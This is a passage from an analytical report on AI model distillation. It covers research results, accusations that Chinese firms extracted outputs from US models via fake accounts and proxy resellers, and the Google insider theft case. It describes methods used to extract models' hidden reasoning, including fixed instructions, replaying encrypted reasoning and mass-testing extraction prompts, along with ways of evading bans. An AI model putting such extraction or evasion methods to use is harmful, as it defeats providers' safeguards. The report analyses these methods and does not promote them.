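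Researchers disagree about how well summarizing a model's reasoning traces protects against distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes tests on coding and defensive security tasks. Student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Javaheri and colleagues found weaker protection when they compared students trained on full traces with students trained on approximate reasoning that another model had reconstructed from summaries and answers. The full traces gave better results at first, but after reinforcement learning the two groups performed about equally well on the harder mathematics tests. This held for traces from both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

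Both results can be right. OpenAI used summaries as they were, while Javaheri and colleagues used a reconstruction. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a Llama model scored 16.4 per cent on MATH500 after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, but 52.4 per cent after training on synthetic traces derived from them. OpenAI also tested different tasks and used only light reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues used student models with no more than 3 billion weights and tested only mathematics, where a page of summary may contain most of what matters. A summary of a long programming job might lose more. On present evidence, hiding traces makes distillation harder work and probably less effective for some tasks, but a determined developer can still learn a good deal from what remains visible.

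### What students have gained in experiments

The first careful study of copying a commercial chatbot, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that student models picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. The researchers trained students of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. People who compared the answers rated the students as competitive with ChatGPT, but more specific tests showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. The researchers concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of imitating commercial ones.

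By 2025, base models had become much stronger, and student models could learn from long reasoning traces. DeepSeek tested the combination by training small models on R1's outputs, using about 800,000 samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). For comparison, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-weight base model of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for more than 10,000 steps, without showing the model any of R1's work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled version was far better at competition mathematics and scored 57.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 40.2 per cent for the model trained directly.

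A Chinese academic and industry team then studied how many samples a student needs. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from the same Qwen base model. They gave R1 all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, collected one response to each, and trained the student on all the responses, including the wrong ones. They compared the student with three models that other teams had trained from the same base using only reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems each. The table includes the best of those three on AIME.

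| Training given to the Qwen2.5-32B base model | AIME 2024, % correct | GPQA Diamond, % correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 34.9 | Hu and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 | 55.0 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems | 50.6 | 48.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| Distillation from 920 R1 responses | 61.2 | 60.0 | Hu and colleagues |
| Distillation from about 800,000 samples | 72.6 | 62.1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
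| For comparison: R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | *DeepSeek-R1* |

The two teams' test settings differed slightly, so small differences between their rows mean little. With 920 examples, the student closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the base model and R1 on AIME. DeepSeek used nearly 900 times as many samples and gained another 11 points on AIME, but only 2 points on GPQA's science questions.

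A few hundred examples can't have taught a model mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have been in the base model already. Hu and colleagues' figures support this. Before training on R1's examples, the base model solved 46.9 per cent of AIME problems at least once in eight attempts, against 16.8 per cent in a single attempt. The examples seem to have taught the student to use knowledge it already had. Its answers to AIME problems grew from about 1,100 tokens to 14,000, and they began to include words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which signal doubt or a change of approach. When the researchers prevented the student from writing such words, its scores fell but stayed comparable, so it had learned more than how to imitate R1's wording.

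*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result with 1,000 questions and traces, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The student solved 50 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, and 57 per cent when it was made to reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The student began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so *s1* is not proof that a thousand examples are enough to make a reasoning model, though people often cite it as such. Hu and colleagues used the plain base model because, they point out, that post-training typically included reinforcement learning.

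These comparisons also make distillation look cheaper than it is for the industry as a whole, because they include the cost of training the student but not the teacher. The low price is available only because someone had already built R1.

### Distillation as a head start

Javaheri and colleagues found almost the opposite of Hu and colleagues. In nearly all their tests, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different teachers. Hu and colleagues used R1, which was far stronger than their student. Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had itself learned by reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems, so the student had less to learn from it. Their tests were also easier. Distillation seems to help most when the teacher is much stronger than the student.

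Students trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning did better than students trained with only one of the two, which is the more useful finding for judging a real competitor. Distillation widened the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

That order works because reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success. Suppose a student solves a certain type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. Only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, 56 per cent of the groups will contain one, and the student will learn far more from the same computing power. The student needs only enough skill from its teacher to succeed occasionally, and its developer can improve it from there using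 problems that a program can check.

A company with enough computing power can do without distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model to reason by reinforcement learning "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces", in runs of thousands of steps. DeepSeek had shown the same with R1-Zero. Distillation saves such a company the labour of writing examples and the slow early part of training, when most attempts fail.

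### Where copying stops

The first limit on distillation is the student's own base model. DeepSeek trained all its students on the same 800,000 samples, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 per cent on the AIME mathematics exam, while the one with 32 billion scored 72.6 per cent. A small model cannot hold as much as a large one, and a poorly trained model lacks the knowledge it needs to learn from the teacher's reasoning traces. Distillation therefore gives the most help to developers who could already build a good model, as the leading Chinese companies can.

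A student also learns mainly what its developer thought to ask about. Hinton and his co-authors showed this by training a student to recognise digits from examples that included no 3s. It got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong. After they corrected a bias against answering "3", it missed only 14, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for other digits. But a student that saw only 7s and 8s got 47.3 per cent of all digits wrong, and 13.2 per cent after a similar correction. Text offers less of this indirect information, so gaps in the prompts should matter more for a language model.

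Reasoning seems to spread further than facts. Hu and colleagues trained their student only on competition mathematics, yet its score on GPQA's questions in biology, physics and chemistry rose from 34.9 to 60.0 per cent. Working carefully through a problem is useful in any science. But a student can't learn a fact about an obscure protein from geometry, and the 2023 students' poor accuracy suggests that they had the same difficulty. Safety training can fail to transfer for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum's briefing warns that a student may acquire strong coding skills but little of the teacher's training to refuse dangerous requests.

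Distillation copies a teacher's errors along with its skills, because the loss rewards a student as much for reproducing a wrong step as a right one. In mathematics this does little damage. R1 got 85.4 per cent of the 920 problems right, so about 134 of Hu and colleagues' examples ended in a wrong answer, but their student still beat its rivals. Reinforcement learning can repair more serious damage. Javaheri and colleagues trained small students on text from a teacher whose performance they had deliberately lowered by 10 or 30 per cent. After reinforcement learning, these students performed almost as well as one that had learned from the undamaged teacher. A student whose teacher had lost 86 per cent of its performance did not recover. All of this depends on having answers to check against, so the same process would not correct a teacher's false claims about history or its habit of flattering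 users.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model as large as the ones Chinese companies sell. The student models here were many times smaller than DeepSeek's V3, and a large model with good post-training has less to gain from a thousand examples. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions against distillers, concede that the size of the benefit is unclear and disputed. Another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training data, and adding them does not always improve the model.

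Whether a student model can outperform its teacher depends on what else it learns from. A student trained only to imitate has the lowest loss when it behaves exactly like the teacher, mistakes included, so the teacher's ability is roughly its ceiling. R1's students scored below R1 on AIME, and the small digit network did slightly worse than the large one. A developer can raise the ceiling somewhat by discarding wrong answers before training or by using several teachers. Hinton and his co-authors distilled ten speech recognition models into one that got 10.7 per cent of words wrong, the same as the ten combined, compared with 10.9 per cent for a single model trained normally.

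In principle, reinforcement learning removes the limit that the teacher's ability sets on the student, because tests can check the student's code even on problems the teacher couldn't solve. None of these experiments shows a student overtaking a frontier teacher this way. To do that, a developer would need hard problems with reliable checks and the computing power for long training runs, and the companies that own the teacher models have more of both.

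## What shows that Chinese companies have distilled US models, and on what scale?

Almost all the evidence comes from US companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models, and from US agencies that have taken up the accusation. No court has examined it, because the US companies have lobbied instead of suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global (2026) that they did so because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' logs, so they can only judge the claims by how specific they are, whether separate accounts agree and whether the dates are possible. The accusers make a good case that several Chinese companies used US models secretly and in bulk, partly for training, but a much weaker one that distillation is the core of those companies' strategy.

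### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began privately raising suspicions about DeepSeek soon after the company released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026). Microsoft had already noticed bulk extraction through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security. In a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions through intermediaries that hide the source of a request. It also wrote that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. The passages that Reuters quoted, in a story carried by The News, give no figure for how much output was collected.

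That same month, Google complained of a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, later told the House committee that Google's report accused Chinese companies. But in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blames companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge and does not mention China. The campaign is therefore weak evidence against any Chinese developer.

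Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the total, but its requests look very much like a model developer's. It had Claude grade answers, as a reward model would, and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

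The White House took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In a June letter to the Senate, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and, according to Caixin Global, about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to a fourth company, Alibaba.

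In a joint advisory on distillation issued on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

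Anthropic's third disclosure, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out the same month and is the most informative. It covers seven companies, five of which are also in the advisory. The other two are the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime. Anthropic gave counts for five of the seven. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days, and the last column assumes 2,000 tokens per exchange.

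| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Tokens, if 2,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | 302 billion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 46 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | 24 billion |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 7 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 billion |

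If these counts are comparable with February's, they show steep growth. On an average day in that July fortnight, DeepSeek sent Claude more than five times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in total in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can only count what it recognises. The June and September figures for Alibaba may also overlap, so adding them together could count some activity twice.

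The companies used different methods. Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to its requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, then replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data.

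OpenAI reported its own case on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company noticed suspicious requests on 1 July. At the peak, on 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users. By the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, there had been 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity. It offered no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

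### Transfer stations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese users who want it generally go through an intermediary, such as a transfer station, a proxy service that resells access to US models and hides who is using them. Anthropic describes operators who open thousands of accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards, or who use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The operators spread their customers' requests over many accounts and replace any that the US company bans. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

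The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies also reach US models through cloud providers and through aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place and strip out information about the user. Some Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which is cheaper than paying for each request.

Many operators also save the exchanges that pass through their accounts and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. MiniMax set up its own transfer station through a shell company. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect training data.

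Anthropic's count for a company could be too low, because a company that buys transcripts can distil Claude without sending it any requests. The count could also be too high if Anthropic mistook traffic from other users of transfer stations for the company's own. Many of those users have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic found one reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, including one who was drafting a grant application for poxvirus research.

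### What the numbers amount to

Anthropic gives the number of exchanges but not their length. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to about 58 billion tokens. The agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which implies roughly 1,000 tokens each, so the assumed 2,000 is at least the right order of magnitude.

The cost depends on the split between text sent and text received. Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6, one of the models Alibaba targeted, was $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received. With 1,000 tokens in each direction, an exchange costs 3 cents:

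28.8 million × (1,000 × $5 + 1,000 × $25) ÷ 1 million ≈ $864,000

The 190 million exchanges in the table would cost about $5.7 million on the same assumptions. Companies that shared subscriptions, or bought from resellers using stolen cards, probably paid less.

Fifty-eight billion tokens is very little compared with the text used to pretrain a large model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many. But 58 billion is a lot compared with published post-training datasets. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train its small models on R1's outputs, and the 28.8 million exchanges are 36 times as many. Even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are more than 160 times as many as the 920 examples used to train a Qwen base model to reason.

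These comparisons make the larger number look more significant than it is, though, because much of the traffic came from agents. An agent sends a new request after almost every action, and each request usually repeats the whole session so far. If a programming session takes 50 requests, 28.8 million exchanges amount to 576,000 sessions, fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, although each session would be longer and probably more useful. Repetition also makes agent traffic expensive. With 20,000 tokens sent and 1,000 received, each exchange would cost 12.5 cents and the total would be $3.6 million, before any discount for repeated text. Alibaba's alleged June total would therefore have cost perhaps $1 million to $4 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

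The same arithmetic casts doubt on the argument in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. At 3 cents each, the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure would have cost $4,500. DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI, but even ten million exchanges would have cost only about $300,000. The $5.6 million does understate the cost of building V3, mainly because, as DeepSeek itself wrote, it covers only the final training run and not the earlier research and experiments.

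### Who used the accounts, and for what?

Fraudulent accounts don't carry their users' real names, so the US companies have to work out who is behind them. In February Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of activity and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic linked MiniMax's campaign to the company in a similar way, then found that its timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

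Tracing an account to a named researcher is strong evidence that someone at the company used it. The match with a product roadmap is much weaker evidence by itself, since AI companies release models so often that many dates would fit. Anthropic has published only descriptions of this evidence, so outsiders have to trust that it interpreted its logs correctly. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the accusations in its February post to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported.

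Even identifying a company with certainty would not show that it was distilling. Chinese engineers like using Claude to write software, and an engineer who does so through a transfer station breaks Anthropic's rules without training a model. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its internal software work. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research model design. Such use is not distillation, though it could help a rival considerably.

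The number of requests per account doesn't settle the question either. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. That is one every 100 seconds around the clock, far too many for a person typing questions but possible for a busy engineer running agents. A company can also make its traffic look normal by using more accounts. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day, and OpenAI's suspicious users averaged four prompts each over two days.

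The content of the requests is more revealing. An ordinary customer has little reason to add the same instruction to millions of requests to make Claude write out its hidden reasoning. One company that Anthropic doesn't name tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale. In ten days in June, Z.AI ran 770,609 exchanges through a process for cleaning extracted reasoning, which has no obvious purpose other than training.

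It is less clear whether Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed customers' questions to Claude to collect training data. They may only have wanted better answers to show the customers. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges, so an unknown share of its 23 million may never have been training data. The same could be true of DeepSeek's 12.1 million.

The last step is to show that the outputs were used to train a particular model. Anthropic says Alibaba's transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 but doesn't explain how it knows what happened on Alibaba's computers. How it knows is fairly clear in SenseTime's case, because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs, so Anthropic could see instructions for the training itself. Anthropic's evidence may be just as direct if Alibaba asked Claude for similar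 help, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

Anthropic and OpenAI support each other on one method of extracting a model's reasoning. Both companies send customers the reasoning in encrypted form, and both say that Moonshot, or people working for it, carried the encrypted version into a new conversation and got the model to turn it back into text. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one company's account alone, because each found the same unusual method in its own logs. The accounts are not fully independent, however, since US laboratories share information about such campaigns and OpenAI published after Anthropic.

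### Dates that don't fit

The advisory's list of models for DeepSeek conflicts with public release dates. The NSA, CISA and FBI name twelve US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

| US model in the advisory's DeepSeek list | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
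|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names of OpenAI products. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. At most three of the twelve models could therefore have helped to train the January 2025 version of R1.

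More generously, the agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families. DeepSeek revised V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 at the end of the year. Claude 3.7 could then have contributed to the revised R1, and GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to V3.2. But that would mean the campaign lasted well beyond mid-2025, so either the end date or the list of models is wrong.

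The list for Moonshot has other flaws. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence permitting almost any use, so a company can train on its outputs openly without breaking any rule. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although they are the same Google image model. The agencies appear to have listed every US model that turned up in connection with a company, without separating forbidden uses from permitted ones. This makes the lists a poor guide to which US model helped to train which Chinese one. It doesn't show that the companies are innocent, and the agencies may have good intelligence that they can't publish.

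According to the advisory, Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Pretraining a large model takes months, so Fable 5 can hardly have influenced K3's base model. But Moonshot could have used it in post-training, for a late round of training examples or to write and grade tasks for reinforcement learning. At the average rate in Anthropic's September figures, Moonshot could have collected 800,000 exchanges, as many as DeepSeek's distillation samples, in little more than three days. That would have left about a month to clean them, train on them and test the result, which is enough time for a well-prepared company. Collection could also have started soon after the release, since Anthropic reported that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours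 of that model's release.

Whether it did so is less clear. Anthropic, which owns Fable 5, wrote that Moonshot's campaign targeted its older Opus models. It also wrote that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more capable Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.AI, which wanted cyber skills and gave up because of Fable's safeguards. The agencies may have had other sources. Moonshot could also have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, in which case Anthropic might not have connected them with Moonshot. Otherwise the two accounts conflict, and Anthropic was in the better position to know.

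According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation hours before. OpenAI later blamed a distillation campaign on Moonshot, but that campaign is weak evidence about K3's training because it peaked more than a week after the model's release.

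### The replies

China's Commerce Ministry gave Beijing's first direct answer to the accusations about K3 in July (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The ministry said the charges lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the extremely short interval between US and Chinese releases, presumably to suggest that copying would have taken longer. When the US agencies issued their advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used around the world. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

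The ministry is right that the public evidence is thin and that distillation is a normal technique. But the main accusation is that Chinese companies used fake accounts to get round a ban, and the ministry does not answer that by calling distillation neutral. Its statement in July named no US company that had distilled a Chinese model. Some probably have, but DeepSeek and others publish models under licences that allow it. The argument about timing is a reason to doubt that Fable 5 shaped K3's base model, but not a reason to doubt distillation during post-training or from models that had been on sale for longer.

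The accused companies have said much less. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, and TechInformed reported that none of the three companies named in Anthropic's February post had responded by publication. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when it covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The companies' silence is not an admission, particularly since they face possible sanctions. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that V3's pretraining data contained web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such material on purpose. That is plausible for pretraining, since ChatGPT's output is common on the internet, but it doesn't address everything in the later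 accusations.

ByteDance is an exception. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have named ByteDance as a distiller. If the report is accurate, at least one leading Chinese company considered distilling rivals' models optional, but expected to progress more slowly without it.

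Chinese scholars mostly criticise the motives behind the accusations. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a May commentary from Fudan University, objects that US laboratories have recast a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" that others could climb. Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Tian's point about motive is fair, since the accusers would gain if their competitors lost access, but it is not evidence about who controlled the accounts.

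Parts of the US industry also resist the official position. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques with misappropriation. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also signed it. These companies have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to developers of all kinds and the others use or distribute open models. They did not dispute that unlawful extraction happens, but wanted specific legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions. In August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and publicly described using distillation throughout its training, according to Caixin Global.

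US laboratories have also trained on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The payment was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Many writers and artists have little sympathy when such a company complains of copying. The comparison weakens the moral case against the distillers more than the factual one. The authors also took their claims to court, which Anthropic has not yet done against its Chinese rivals.

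## What have insiders taken, and when can the theft be tied to the Chinese state?

US courts have examined theft by insiders far more closely than distillation. They have convicted engineers who took AI secrets while preparing to work for Chinese companies, but prosecutors have found it much harder to prove that an engineer meant to help the Chinese government. The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, has the fullest record. A jury convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage, but the judge later acquitted him of espionage.

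### How Ding copied Google's files

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that lets thousands of AI chips in a data centre work together. In 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies without success, according to The Wire China. In May 2022 he had a call with the chairman of Rongshu Lianzhi, a small Beijing technology company. He first uploaded confidential files on 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). In June Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month.

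He pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a private Google account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he transferred 1,255 documents, or some 14,000 pages, over about a year. The government argued that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets.

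Google's security staff testified that one of their systems recorded about 3 trillion data points on employees each day, and that another recorded six million uploads and downloads. One engineer's transfers were hard to find among them, and pasting the text into Notes made this harder because it removed the author's name, the folder and other details that Google's software used to recognise confidential documents.

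Other checks failed too. Google's systems were supposed to raise an alarm if an employee's badge and computer appeared in different places. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, his intern scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days, and no one noticed the mismatch. Google did notice 66 files he had uploaded that month. Ding told an investigator he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

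Google discovered the main theft at the end of December, more than 19 months after Ding's first upload, when someone outside the company reported that he had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing.

### Two start-ups and a talent programme

Ding spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. He and the company's chairman planned to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. The investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned them down because the pitch lacked technical detail.

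In April 2023 Ding left Rongshu and set up a company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. It eventually had two full-time employees and one part-time. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds and trains new companies. Prosecutors said he tricked the programme by recording himself explaining Google's technology as if it were his own product. They also said he created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to supply a reference. MiraclePlus took a 7 per cent stake in November. Four days later, in his slides at its investor event, Ding offered to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

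Ding's dealings with public bodies also date from late 2023. Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, discussed investing 10 million yuan. Ding met officials of a technology zone in Chongqing and listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon as a prospective customer. In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai's Xuhui district. The Chinese government uses such programmes to attract researchers from abroad with salaries, research funds or laboratory space. Ding wrote that his product would help China match international standards in computing infrastructure.

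FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### What the files could have given a rival

Ding's files described the machines Google uses to train its models. The indictment mentions no weights, training data or method for building a model such as Gemini. Its seven categories of secrets cover three kinds of equipment.

| Equipment described in the files | Possible use to a Chinese company | What the company would still need |
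|---|---|---|
| TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself, with their machines and software | Guidance on designing a similar chip and connecting thousands of them | Chip designers and an advanced factory |
| Google's machines and software for GPUs, the AI chips it buys from others | Ways to make a large cluster run efficiently | The GPUs, working code and time to adapt the design |
| Google's SmartNIC, a card that speeds up traffic between machines | A faster network | A manufacturer for the card and machines that suit it |

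Expert witnesses disagreed about the value of this material. The government's experts testified that it would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a system that took Google over ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents at issue. Novak probably went too far, since a good design document can save engineers from repeating failed experiments, but they would still have much work to do to turn the design into a working supercomputer.

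The GPU material was probably the most useful, because Chinese companies also run large clusters of GPUs. But a rival would still have had to separate general lessons from details that made sense only inside Google. A recruiter for one company that considered hiring Ding raised a similar concern, telling him that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because its infrastructure was so self-contained.

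The defence also argued that the documents were not secret, because more than 160,000 employees could open many of them and some of the contents had appeared in patents, but the jury was not persuaded. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, though he did download them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. There is no sign that the files contributed to a Chinese model or chip, so this theft probably did nothing to shorten the US lead. A better-organised thief backed by a large company might have saved that company a good deal of engineering work.

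### Stealing for profit and stealing for a government

US law treats trade secret theft and economic espionage as separate crimes. Both require a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

Trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended someone other than the owner to profit and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, and prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality". Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that an instrumentality is any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned company can therefore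 qualify, but an ordinary private company in China does not.

Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before the trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law required neither sponsorship nor disclosure, as reported in Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit could be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as economic, but it had to go to the government and not just to China as a country. Chhabria already doubted that Ding had wanted to help anyone but himself. He let the charges proceed largely because an internal Zhisuan memo described plans to work with public universities and local governments.

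That memo was dated 14 December 2023, almost eight months after the period covered by the charges ended. The jury still convicted Ding in January 2026 on all seven counts of economic espionage and all seven counts of trade secret theft, with one count of each crime for each category of trade secret. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

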